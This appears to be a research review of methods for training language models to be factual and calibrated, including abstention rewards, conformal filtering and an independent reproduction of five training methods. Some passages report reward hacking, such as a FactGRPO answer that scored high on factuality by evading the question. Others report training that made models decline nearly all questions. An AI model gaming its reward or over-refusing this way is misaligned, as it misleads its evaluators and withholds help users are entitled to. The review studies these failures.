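Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer is worth one point and a model has a 30% chance of guessing Klara Venzel's birth year correctly, a guess earns 0.3 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is:

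p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The table gives the expected score for answering under three thresholds.

| Chance of being right | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (penalty of 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

(The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

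Some school exams already penalise wrong answers, and so do some hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the confidence threshold for answering stated in the instructions and added to widely used benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for software repair. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may score best on one test and a bold one on another. One model could do best at every stated threshold, but a fixed habit of declining would not be enough, because the model would need to estimate accurately how likely each of its answers was to be right.

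The proof shows that common benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much they have influenced any particular model. Other parts of later training may also harm calibration. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Declining whole questions

Binary RAR, which gives one verdict on the whole answer, removes the incentive to guess because "I don't know" earns the full reward. Even a guess with a 99% chance of being right has a lower expected reward. Only the drift penalty keeps the model from declining every question.

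Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the trained Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a multiple-choice science test. They told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, then ran a separate test in which it had to answer. The table gives percentages of all questions unless stated otherwise. The shares of right answers in the first row and of questions declined before training are calculated from the published figures.

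| Result | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| Declined | 8.4 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 27.5 |
| Right, as a share of attempted questions | 22.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 60.9 |
| Right when it had to answer | 20.2 | 20.6 | 48.2 | 48.8 |

The paper's abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers", but these are percentage points. The relative reductions are larger, at 62% and 43%.

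The model was more likely to decline questions it would have answered wrongly. On PopQA, right answers fell by 2.4 points and wrong answers by 44.4 points. Declining the same number of extra questions at random would have reduced right answers by about 10 points. On GPQA, right answers fell by 4.6 points, compared with about 13 if the model had declined at random. Accuracy when the model had to answer barely changed, so the drop in right answers did not come from lost knowledge.

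Chen, Asai and colleagues take this as a sign of better calibration, but their main results include neither ECE nor the Brier score. The training may have made the model better at recognizing what it knows, or it may only have taught the model to act on an ability it already had. Their explanation fits the second possibility better, since they say the original model could already express uncertainty and the reward encouraged it to do so. A direct test would be to rank the original model's answers by confidence, drop the least confident until it declines as often as the trained model, and compare the two models' accuracy on their remaining answers.

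The trained model is also still overconfident in one sense. When it answers a PopQA question instead of saying "I don't know", it is wrong 60% of the time.

A prompt can make models more willing to decline to answer, without any training. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* found that when two models were invited to say "I don't know", they expressed some doubt in most of the errors they had persistently made with confidence. Errors with some expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32% of all errors. Detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of the confident errors that remained, compared with 34% of the confident errors made without the instruction. A model that declines more often may therefore still make the errors that readers are least likely to question.

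### A confidence for each claim

A model's confidence can vary from claim to claim in a long answer, so a single confidence for the whole answer is not much use. The simplest way to get a confidence for each claim is to ask the model for a number. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that in several closed models, the probabilities stated in words were better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. Results for Llama 2 70B were mixed, and the tests covered only short answers.

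Bouchard and colleagues compared stated confidence with other ways of scoring the claims in long answers. Most of these require the model to write ten more answers to the same prompt. The entailment method measures how strongly those answers imply the claim. Two other methods, closeness and PageRank, use a network that links each claim to the answers that imply it. Closeness scores a claim by its distance from everything else in the network, and PageRank scores it by how often a random walk would land on it.

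The table shows results for biographies. "Ranking" is the chance that a method scores a true claim above a false one. The last row is calculated for a model that gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every claim.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ranking (%) | ECE | Brier | GPT-4o: ranking (%) | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 79 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 72 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
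| Closeness | 80 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 73 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| PageRank | 77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 69 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence | 65 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 61 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Same number for every claim | 50 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

PageRank ranks claims fairly well, but its scores are useless as probabilities. The last row has a perfect ECE but gives no information about which claims are wrong. So neither a good ranking nor a low ECE is enough by itself.

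Stated confidence does poorly here, with a worse Brier score than the single repeated number for both models. Across five models and two sets of questions, its ECE ranged from 0.06 to 0.28 and its ranking score from 58% to 69%. Entailment ranked claims correctly 67–79% of the time.

These scores are more useful for removing claims. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this removed about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

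### Training a model to state its confidence

Writing ten extra answers is slow, so Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train models to add a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence as they write. A checker rates how correct the sentence is, and the main part of the reward is:

reward = λ × average of [1 + (f × log c + (1 − f) × log(1 − c)) ÷ R]

Here f is the checker's rating and c is the model's confidence, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The average is over the sentences in the answer, λ sets the size of the reward, and R is a constant that scales the logarithms.

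The logarithmic part has its highest expected value when the model states the actual probability that a sentence is right. Suppose that probability is 70%. The expected value is −0.61 if the model states 70%, −0.69 if it states 50%, and −0.76 if it states 90%. Overconfidence lowers the expected value more in this example because the penalty for a wrong sentence is 2.3 at a stated 90%, compared with 0.7 at 50%.

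This reward does not penalise a false sentence if the model marks it as doubtful, so the model has less incentive to stay silent than under Binary RAR. Smaller reward terms also encourage informative answers. However, a confident true sentence still earns more than a doubtful one, so the model could raise its reward by writing only safe sentences.

Zhang and colleagues address this problem with two tests. In one, the model writes an answer and scores its own sentences. In the other, it scores the sentences of a fixed answer, so it cannot do better by changing what it says. With Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they report that their method gives better calibration than existing methods in both tests and runs about 20 times as fast as methods that sample several answers. The fixed-answer test is the more direct evidence that training can improve calibration itself.

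The scores apply to whole sentences, so a score of 5 could mean uncertainty about the entire sentence, or high confidence in one half and low confidence in the other. Linguistic calibration, which Band and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead trains the model to include phrases such as "I believe" in the text. These phrases can point to a particular claim, but Zhang and colleagues note that they are harder for programs to process than numbers.

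### Leaving out doubtful claims

Calibration-Aware Generation, which *Only Say What You Know* introduced in May 2026, has the model judge its reasoning before it writes the answer. To prepare the training data:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning. A step is "reliable" if the supported share reaches a set threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise.
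3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or toning down anything that came from unreliable steps.

The model then learns to imitate the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer. When answering users, it writes the labels itself, without an outside checker. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 68% to 80%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained only information from the original text.

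The table gives average F1@K on five sets of questions. F1@K combines precision with the number of supported claims. Two rows give results for training that omits either the labels or the rewritten answers.

| Training | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 61.5 |
| Declining when likely to be wrong | 44.2 | 24.2 |
| Binary RAR | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Labels, but original answers | 68.0 | 65.0 |
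| Rewritten answers, but no labels | 69.7 | 67.8 |
| Labels and rewritten answers | 73.1 | 71.8 |

Declining whole questions scored badly because it discards every true claim in the answer, and F1@K gives no credit for refusals. Labels alone improved Qwen's answers very little, and rewritten answers alone helped somewhat more. Using both was 3 to 4 points better than rewritten answers alone, so the model seems to benefit from judging its reasoning and then acting on that judgment.

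Another experiment supports this by showing that the labels affect what the model says. When the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", the model wrote longer answers, and when they did the reverse, it wrote shorter ones.

Training shortened the Qwen models' answers by 56–63% but their reasoning by only 3–13%. F1@K still rose, so the removed text probably contained few supported claims that counted toward the target. However, VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the models may partly have learned what VeriScore accepts.

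Despite the method's name, the evidence for calibration is limited to ranking. The researchers found that the labels separated accurate steps from inaccurate ones clearly better than an untrained model did when asked to judge the steps. They did not report expected calibration error. The "reliable" label isn't tied to any particular accuracy, so a reader cannot tell whether to expect 70% or 95% of such steps to be right.

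### Choosing an error rate in advance

Conformal filtering turns a ranking into a promise about errors. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024. It sets the cut-off as follows:

1. Collect answers to a set of calibration questions, split them into claims and score every claim.
2. Check the claims. For each answer, find the lowest cut-off that removes every unsupported claim.
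3. Sort these cut-offs from lowest to highest. With n answers and an allowed error rate of α, choose the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. In new answers, drop every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off.

Suppose an answer about Venzel has four claims. Her nationality scores 0.9, her textbook 0.8, her birth year 0.6 and her marriage 0.5, and only the birth year is wrong. Removing the false claim requires a cut-off just above 0.6, which also removes the true claim about her marriage.

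With α = 0.05, the method guarantees at least a 95% chance that a new answer will contain no unsupported claims after filtering. This guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor, but poor scores make the method remove more true claims.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The new question and the calibration questions must be exchangeable, meaning they could equally well have come in any order from the same pool. If developers calibrate on questions about famous chemists and users ask about obscure ones, the guarantee no longer holds. The checks on the calibration claims must also be correct. The cut-off will be too low if the verifier accepts false claims and needlessly high if it rejects true ones.

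Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the method on models that search for documents in several rounds before answering. They scored each claim by multiplying its similarity to a retrieved document by that document's similarity to the question. Before filtering, 56–76% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and the questions. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to 96–97%.

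But an answer with no claims left counts as fully supported. The table shows how much of GPT-4o-mini's output remained on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Target (%) | Claims kept (%) | Answers with any claims left (%) | Fully supported, among those answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90 | 27.9 | 51.8 | 83.8 |
| HotpotQA | 95 | 5.2 | 10.8 | 78.5 |
| Natural Questions | 90 | 19.7 | 32.0 | 73.9 |
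| Natural Questions | 95 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 71.7 |
| TriviaQA | 90 | 60.3 | 78.0 | 89.5 |
| TriviaQA | 95 | 31.1 | 48.4 | 95.1 |

On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, raising the target to 95% left only about one answer in ten with any content. Those answers were slightly less reliable than the non-empty answers at the 90% target. The guarantee held because the rest were empty.

The small samples probably made the losses worse. Each test split 60 answers into 30 for calibration and 30 for evaluation, and the results are averages over 100 splits of the same 60. With 30 calibration answers and a 95% target, the rule uses the highest of the 30 cut-offs, so a single false claim with a very high score can leave most of the new answers empty. More calibration data would reduce the influence of such outliers, and a better scoring method would preserve more true claims. Even then, the 95% would apply to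 all answers, including the empty ones, rather than only to the answers a reader sees.

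## Do the reported gains survive independent tests?

Teams that invent a training method usually test it themselves, often with the same verifier that supplied the reward. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the three-part reward by Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. They rebuilt each method in its original setting, using the released code, data and models where these existed. They then applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B and compared the results on the same questions. They could not fully reproduce any method's reported results, and on the shared test no method clearly beat Llama 3.1 8B without the added training.

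### How FAITH works

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds to each question a description of what the model seems to know. To prepare the training data, the model answers every question six times. It "knows" the answer if at least one attempt is right, and it is "honest" if all six attempts mean the same thing. Suppose Klara Venzel was born in 1914. If the model answers 1914 four times and 1911 twice, it knows the answer but is not honest. If it answers 1911 all six times, it is honest but does not know the answer.

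The model then trains with PPO and this reward:

reward = (1 for a right answer, otherwise 0) + (+2, +1, −1 or −2, depending on the state)

The state is a property of the question, so the second term is the same for every answer to that question. As the formula is written, only the first term can make one answer score higher than another, and declining to answer scores no higher than a wrong guess.

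For new questions, a separate model predicts the state. After the trained model answers, another model reads three Wikipedia passages and corrects the answer. This correction step seems to matter most, since the published gain in precision averages about 10 points with it and 1.2 points without it.

### Rebuilding the methods in their own settings

| Method | What reproduced | What did not | Likely reasons |
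|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME, on Llama 2 70B | More accurate biographies than ordinary preference training | Equal helpfulness: it won 38% of comparisons, against a published 51% | The original reward models were never released, and the original judge is no longer available |
| FactAlign, on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B | The released Llama model gained 2.7 points of F1@100 | A retrained Gemma model lost 2.6 points, against a published gain of 24.8 | The retraining left out general-purpose preference data |
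| KnowRL, on a 7B DeepSeek model | The released model's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted | The reward reached in training: −0.64, against about −0.1 | Training is sensitive to its settings, and the released settings differ from the paper's |
| FactGRPO, on Llama 3.1 8B | Neither main gain, though precision rose by 1 to 3 points | Precision gains of about 20 points, and more supported claims | The run had 11% of the published training steps and trained only small adapters |
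| FAITH, on Llama 3 8B | Gains on two of four question sets | The average gain: 0.3 points, against 1.2 without the Wikipedia step | The reinforcement learning used only about 11% of the training prompts |

The FLAME result is weaker than its entry suggests. The rebuilt model's FActScore on biographies was 54.2, above the published 47.9, but the comparison models also scored higher than in the original paper. FLAME's lead over ordinary preference training fell from 5.6 points to 2.6, and its lead over ordinary supervised training alone fell from 3.2 points to 0.3.

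FactAlign's released model provides the best evidence of a real gain. On 190 prompts, it made 19% fewer unsupported claims than the original Llama model and 6% more supported ones. The gain was similar when a copy of Wikipedia replaced web search as the evidence. The failed Gemma run is consistent with the original paper, which had also found no gain without the general-purpose data. Factuality labels alone therefore did not produce the published 25-point improvement.

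KnowRL's SimpleQA result reproduced, but this is because the published accuracy leaves out questions the model declines to answer. The released model declined 93% of the questions, up from 10% before training.

| 500 SimpleQA questions | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 51 | 465 |
| Right | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Right, as a share of attempted questions | 2.0% | 5.7% |

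The model made far fewer errors, but the rise in accuracy is based on two right answers. If it had randomly chosen which 35 questions to attempt, it would have got about one right.

The reward used by Ren and colleagues encourages refusals. A right answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns 3p − 1 points on average, which is more than a refusal earns only if p is above two thirds. Four of the reproduction runs refused 97–100% of training questions by the end. These runs either skipped the preliminary supervised stage or used the released learning rate, which is ten times the one in the paper. A run that included the supervised stage and used the paper's learning rate refused only 0.2%.

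### Five methods on one model

For the shared test, Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters, which are parameters added to a model to change its behaviour while its original parameters stay fixed. They scored long answers with VeriScore. "Filtered" F1@K excludes claims that do not address the prompt.

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported claims in biographies (%) | Filtered F1@K, biographies | Supported claims, general prompts (%) | Filtered F1@K, general prompts |
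|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1 | 0.325 | 61.8 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 0.324 | 62.1 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 0.326 | 59.8 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 0.291 | 58.2 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2 | 0.342 | 62.4 | 0.489 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 0.036 | 10.1 | 0.012 |

FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its typical biography was only three words long, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The only other significant improvement was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in filtered F1@K on biographies, which was no longer significant when K rose from 20 to 23.

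The test could therefore detect quite small differences, and gains close to the published 20 points would have been obvious. KnowRL's drop in precision on biographies was also significant.

The next table shows how the models did on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and on the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which invite answers based on common misconceptions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures.

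| Model | SimpleQA: right / wrong / declined (%) | TruthfulQA: right / wrong / declined (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 41.6 / 47.6 / 10.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 42.4 / 46.8 / 10.8 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 43.5 / 45.4 / 11.1 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 40.3 / 47.3 / 12.4 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 / 41.4 | 23.1 / 40.1 / 36.8 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 80.1 / 2.9 |

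The model trained with FactGRPO answered more SimpleQA questions than the untrained model, but it gave only 18 more right answers and 380 more wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, its accuracy was 18 points lower. FactGRPO was designed for long answers, and the trained model's replies to SimpleQA questions were almost five times as long as the untrained model's.

FLAME did slightly better on SimpleQA than its accuracy suggests, because it gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones.

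FAITH did badly on biographies and on both sets of short questions, and it never declined a SimpleQA question. However, the rebuilt version used in these tests lacked the Wikipedia step. The biographies are arguably an unfair test because Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, but Amatya and colleagues reply that the paper presents FAITH as a general method for factuality.

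### Were the rewards to blame?

Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favoured format, length or brevity over accuracy. In one of their examples from FactGRPO, the model responded that it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez and then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 for factuality, where the maximum is just under 1. In another, the answer explained the origin of a man's name instead of describing his life, and scored 0.75.

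These answers came from a run that accidentally left out the relevance term. But adding it back made no measurable difference, probably because the term can contribute at most 0.1.

The examples show that the reward can be exploited, but not that training taught the model to exploit it. True but irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest share among the methods that wrote full-length answers. Its biographies contained about 1.1 such claims on average, compared with 1.4 in the untrained model's. On general prompts, FactGRPO averaged more of them than the untrained model, 4.4 compared with 4.0.

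The timing of the changes is a bigger problem for this diagnosis. Four of the methods first train the model to imitate example answers (the supervised stage) and then train it on preferences or rewards. The table gives the share of claims in the model's biographies that were supported after each stage. Before either stage, the model scored 35.1%.

| Method | After the supervised stage (%) | After the full method (%) |
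|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| KnowRL | 27.0 | 28.1 |
| FactGRPO | 35.3 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 37.3 | 37.4 |

In these experiments, the supervised example answers explain the faults better than the rewards do, because the second stage of training, which used the rewards, changed very little. KnowRL's answers were already longer and less accurate before its reward was used. FAITH's biographies had already shrunk to three words, because its supervised examples were short quiz answers. FactGRPO's drop on TruthfulQA also came from the supervised stage.

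Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of reward hacking in their original experiments, where they trained for longer and changed one part of the reward at a time. Without the relevance term, their model's answers became less helpful.

### Was the training strong enough?

The rebuilt FactGRPO run took 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original. Its average reward rose from 0.704 over the first 80 steps to 0.718 over the last 80, which is small compared with the variation between batches. Because the reward barely rose, the run does not test what happens when a model learns to earn a high reward.

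The use of adapters may have weakened the training further. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than training all of a model's parameters does, but Amatya and colleagues kept the published rate, which Chen and colleagues had chosen for training all the parameters. All the training for the shared test took about 140 processor-hours, which the original FactGRPO set-up, with its 72 processors, would use in about two hours.

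A short reward stage cannot fully explain the difference in results, however, because the gains from FactGRPO's supervised stage also failed to reproduce. Chen and colleagues reported that this stage alone raised precision from 25.9% to 36.5% on biographies and from 60.2% to 70.1% on general prompts. Amatya and colleagues used the same 3,000 examples and found almost no change on either.

Differences in the tests could explain some of the gap on biographies, where the untrained model scored 35.1% in one study and 25.9% in the other. They are a less likely explanation for the gap on general prompts, where the untrained model's scores were within two points of each other. Weak training is another possible explanation, since the finished model used the required reasoning format in only 60% of its answers to general prompts, although the supervised stage was meant to teach that format. Repeating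 this stage with all parameters trained would test that explanation with fairly little compute.

The shared version of FLAME also broke one of the method's main rules, that a model should learn factual answers from its own text. It reused answers written by Llama 2 70B to train Llama 3.1 8B. A poor result is therefore weak evidence against FLAME as Lin and colleagues designed it.

Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, longer training or full training could give different results. They also ran each method only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs. The study shows that the reported gains are hard to achieve with limited compute, but not that the methods fail when carried out in full.

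The team contacted the inventors of all five methods about differences between the papers and the released material. Only the FAITH team had replied by publication. It supplied the missing data for the Wikipedia step and confirmed that the settings for Llama 3 were lost. The other four teams do not appear to have published a response.

### Other tests of the same rewards

Two other teams trained models with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own methods. *Only Say What You Know* used a version with terms for detail and relevance, similar to the FactGRPO reward. The table compares its F1@K results with those of Amatya and colleagues, before relevance filtering and on a 100-point scale. The two studies used different VeriScore settings, so only the changes in scores are comparable.

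| Study and model | Biographies, before → after | General prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0 → 38.3 | 61.5 → 62.6 |
| *Only Say What You Know*, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2 → 55.0 | 71.6 → 75.6 |
| *Only Say What You Know*, Qwen3-4B | 35.3 → 32.0 | 67.9 → 68.3 |
| *Only Say What You Know*, Qwen3-8B | 39.9 → 40.0 | 73.7 → 74.1 |
| *Only Say What You Know*, Qwen3-14B | 43.5 → 47.7 | 76.1 → 77.8 |

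On the same Llama model, the second study found gains about four to five times as large. Some of that may come from an extra round of supervised training, which the Llama models needed because they do not normally reason before answering. The two smaller Qwen models scored slightly lower after training, with their averages over the study's five question sets falling from 60.6 to 59.9 and from 65.6 to 65.2. Binary RAR gave much the same pattern, with Llama gaining 6.6 points on average and the two smaller Qwen models changing by less than a point.

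A model can make fewer false claims even if its F1@K stays flat or drops slightly, because the score also falls when the model leaves out true claims. When Chen, Asai and colleagues compared Binary RAR with a VeriScore reward, the VeriScore reward cut the share of unsupported claims by about 20 percentage points on both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

These gains are more convincing than most because training and testing used different checkers. Qwen3-32B supplied the verdicts for the training reward, while models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family extracted and judged the claims in the test. The team was also promoting a rival method, so it had no reason to overstate this one's gains.

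The answers got worse in other ways. Besides its large drop on AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B fell from 18.7 to 14.9 on Arena-Hard, a similar test with harder requests. Its maths and programming results barely changed. This reward apparently had no relevance term, so the run supports the claim that such rewards reduce unsupported statements. It does not show that the full FactGRPO reward does so without making answers less helpful.

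### Use in a released model

Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, trained a medical model on claim-level verdicts and released its weights. *Baichuan-M3* describes a system in which a small model splits each answer into claims and a search-based verifier labels them supported, refuted or uncertain. Answers to the same medical question tend to repeat the same claims, so the system stores verdicts and reuses them when a new claim means nearly the same thing. Reusing verdicts cut web searches by about 85%, but it can cause mistakes, for example when two claims differ only in the dose of a drug.

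Baichuan penalises false claims only once an answer is otherwise good. A checklist first gives the answer a task reward between 0 and 1. The penalty for refuted and uncertain claims is then multiplied by:

weight = σ(10 × (task reward − 0.85) ÷ 0.2)

The weight is below 0.01 at a task reward of 0.75, exactly 0.5 at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95. A model therefore gets little reward for a short, safe answer that misses most of the checklist.

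| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims (%) | Uncertain claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without factuality training | 66.2 | 4.68 | 3.64 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45 | 2.07 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 63.3 | 2.37 | 2.78 |

Baichuan's factuality training nearly halved the refuted claims in a 235-billion-parameter model's answers, and lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, by about one point. The model is much larger than those in the academic studies. However, Baichuan measured the drop in refuted claims with a stronger version of the checker it had used in training, and no outside team appears to have repeated the test.

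Baichuan also checked whether the model's claims matched what the model seemed to believe when asked about them separately. After the training, 44.9% of the refuted claims did, a larger share than before. Baichuan concludes that the training mainly stopped the model from contradicting what it knew, and did not teach it new facts. The company calls the remaining errors mostly "honest", although fewer than half matched the model's apparent beliefs.

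OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published a comparable account. OpenAI counts false claims when it evaluates its models, but it has not disclosed whether it also used such counts as a training reward for GPT-5 or its successors.
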